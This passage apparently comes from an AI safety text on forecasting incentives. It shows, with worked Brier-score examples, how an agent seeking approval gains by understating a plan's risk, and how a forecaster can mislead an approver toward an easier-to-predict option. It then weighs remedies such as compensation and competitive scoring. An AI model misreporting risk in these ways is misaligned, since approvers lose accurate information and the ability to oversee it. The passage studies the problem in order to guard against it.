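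An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a similar interest in approval. Suppose it believes that a plan has a 10% risk, and the approver refuses anything above 5%. The plan also runs in a copy, so the agent's forecast is scored whether or not the plan is approved. Stating 4% worsens the agent's expected Brier score by only $(0.10-0.04)^2=0.0036$. If approval is worth more to the agent than that, it benefits from understating the risk. Reporting a 2% risk as zero worsens the expected score by 0.0004.

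Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster compensation that cancels their interest in the decision. An agent would then receive as much reward when the person refuses the plan as when they approve it. The compensation has to match the interest, and nobody knows precisely how much a trained language model favours approval. Boutilier shows that even approximate knowledge of the interest can limit how much the forecaster gains from misreporting.

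Even a forecaster with no interest in approval can have a reason to mislead when only the chosen plan runs. An example adapted from Boeken and colleagues has an approver choosing between two ways of recovering a damaged file. The first works half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the approver chooses the first, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first works only 20% of the time, the approver chooses the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false 20% is never scored because the first method never runs.

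*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several remedies for this problem. One is to choose at random, so that every option has some chance of running, but Hudson objects that people can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action. Another is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the approver, which requires a numerical value for every outcome. Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. With $n$ of them, forecaster $i$ receives

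$$S_i=s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j$$

where $s_i$ is its own accuracy score, with higher being better. Steering the approver towards an easier prediction raises everyone's score equally, so no one gains from it. In Hudson's small experiments, training on this objective improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

Competition doesn't cancel an incentive that all the forecasters share, such as getting the plan approved. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistake, in which case both score zero and the scores don't reveal it. It is safer to leave the forecast to a simulator that gains nothing from approval. Tuning that simulator to produce rollouts that users approve would give it the same incentive as the agent, so its developer has to avoid doing so.
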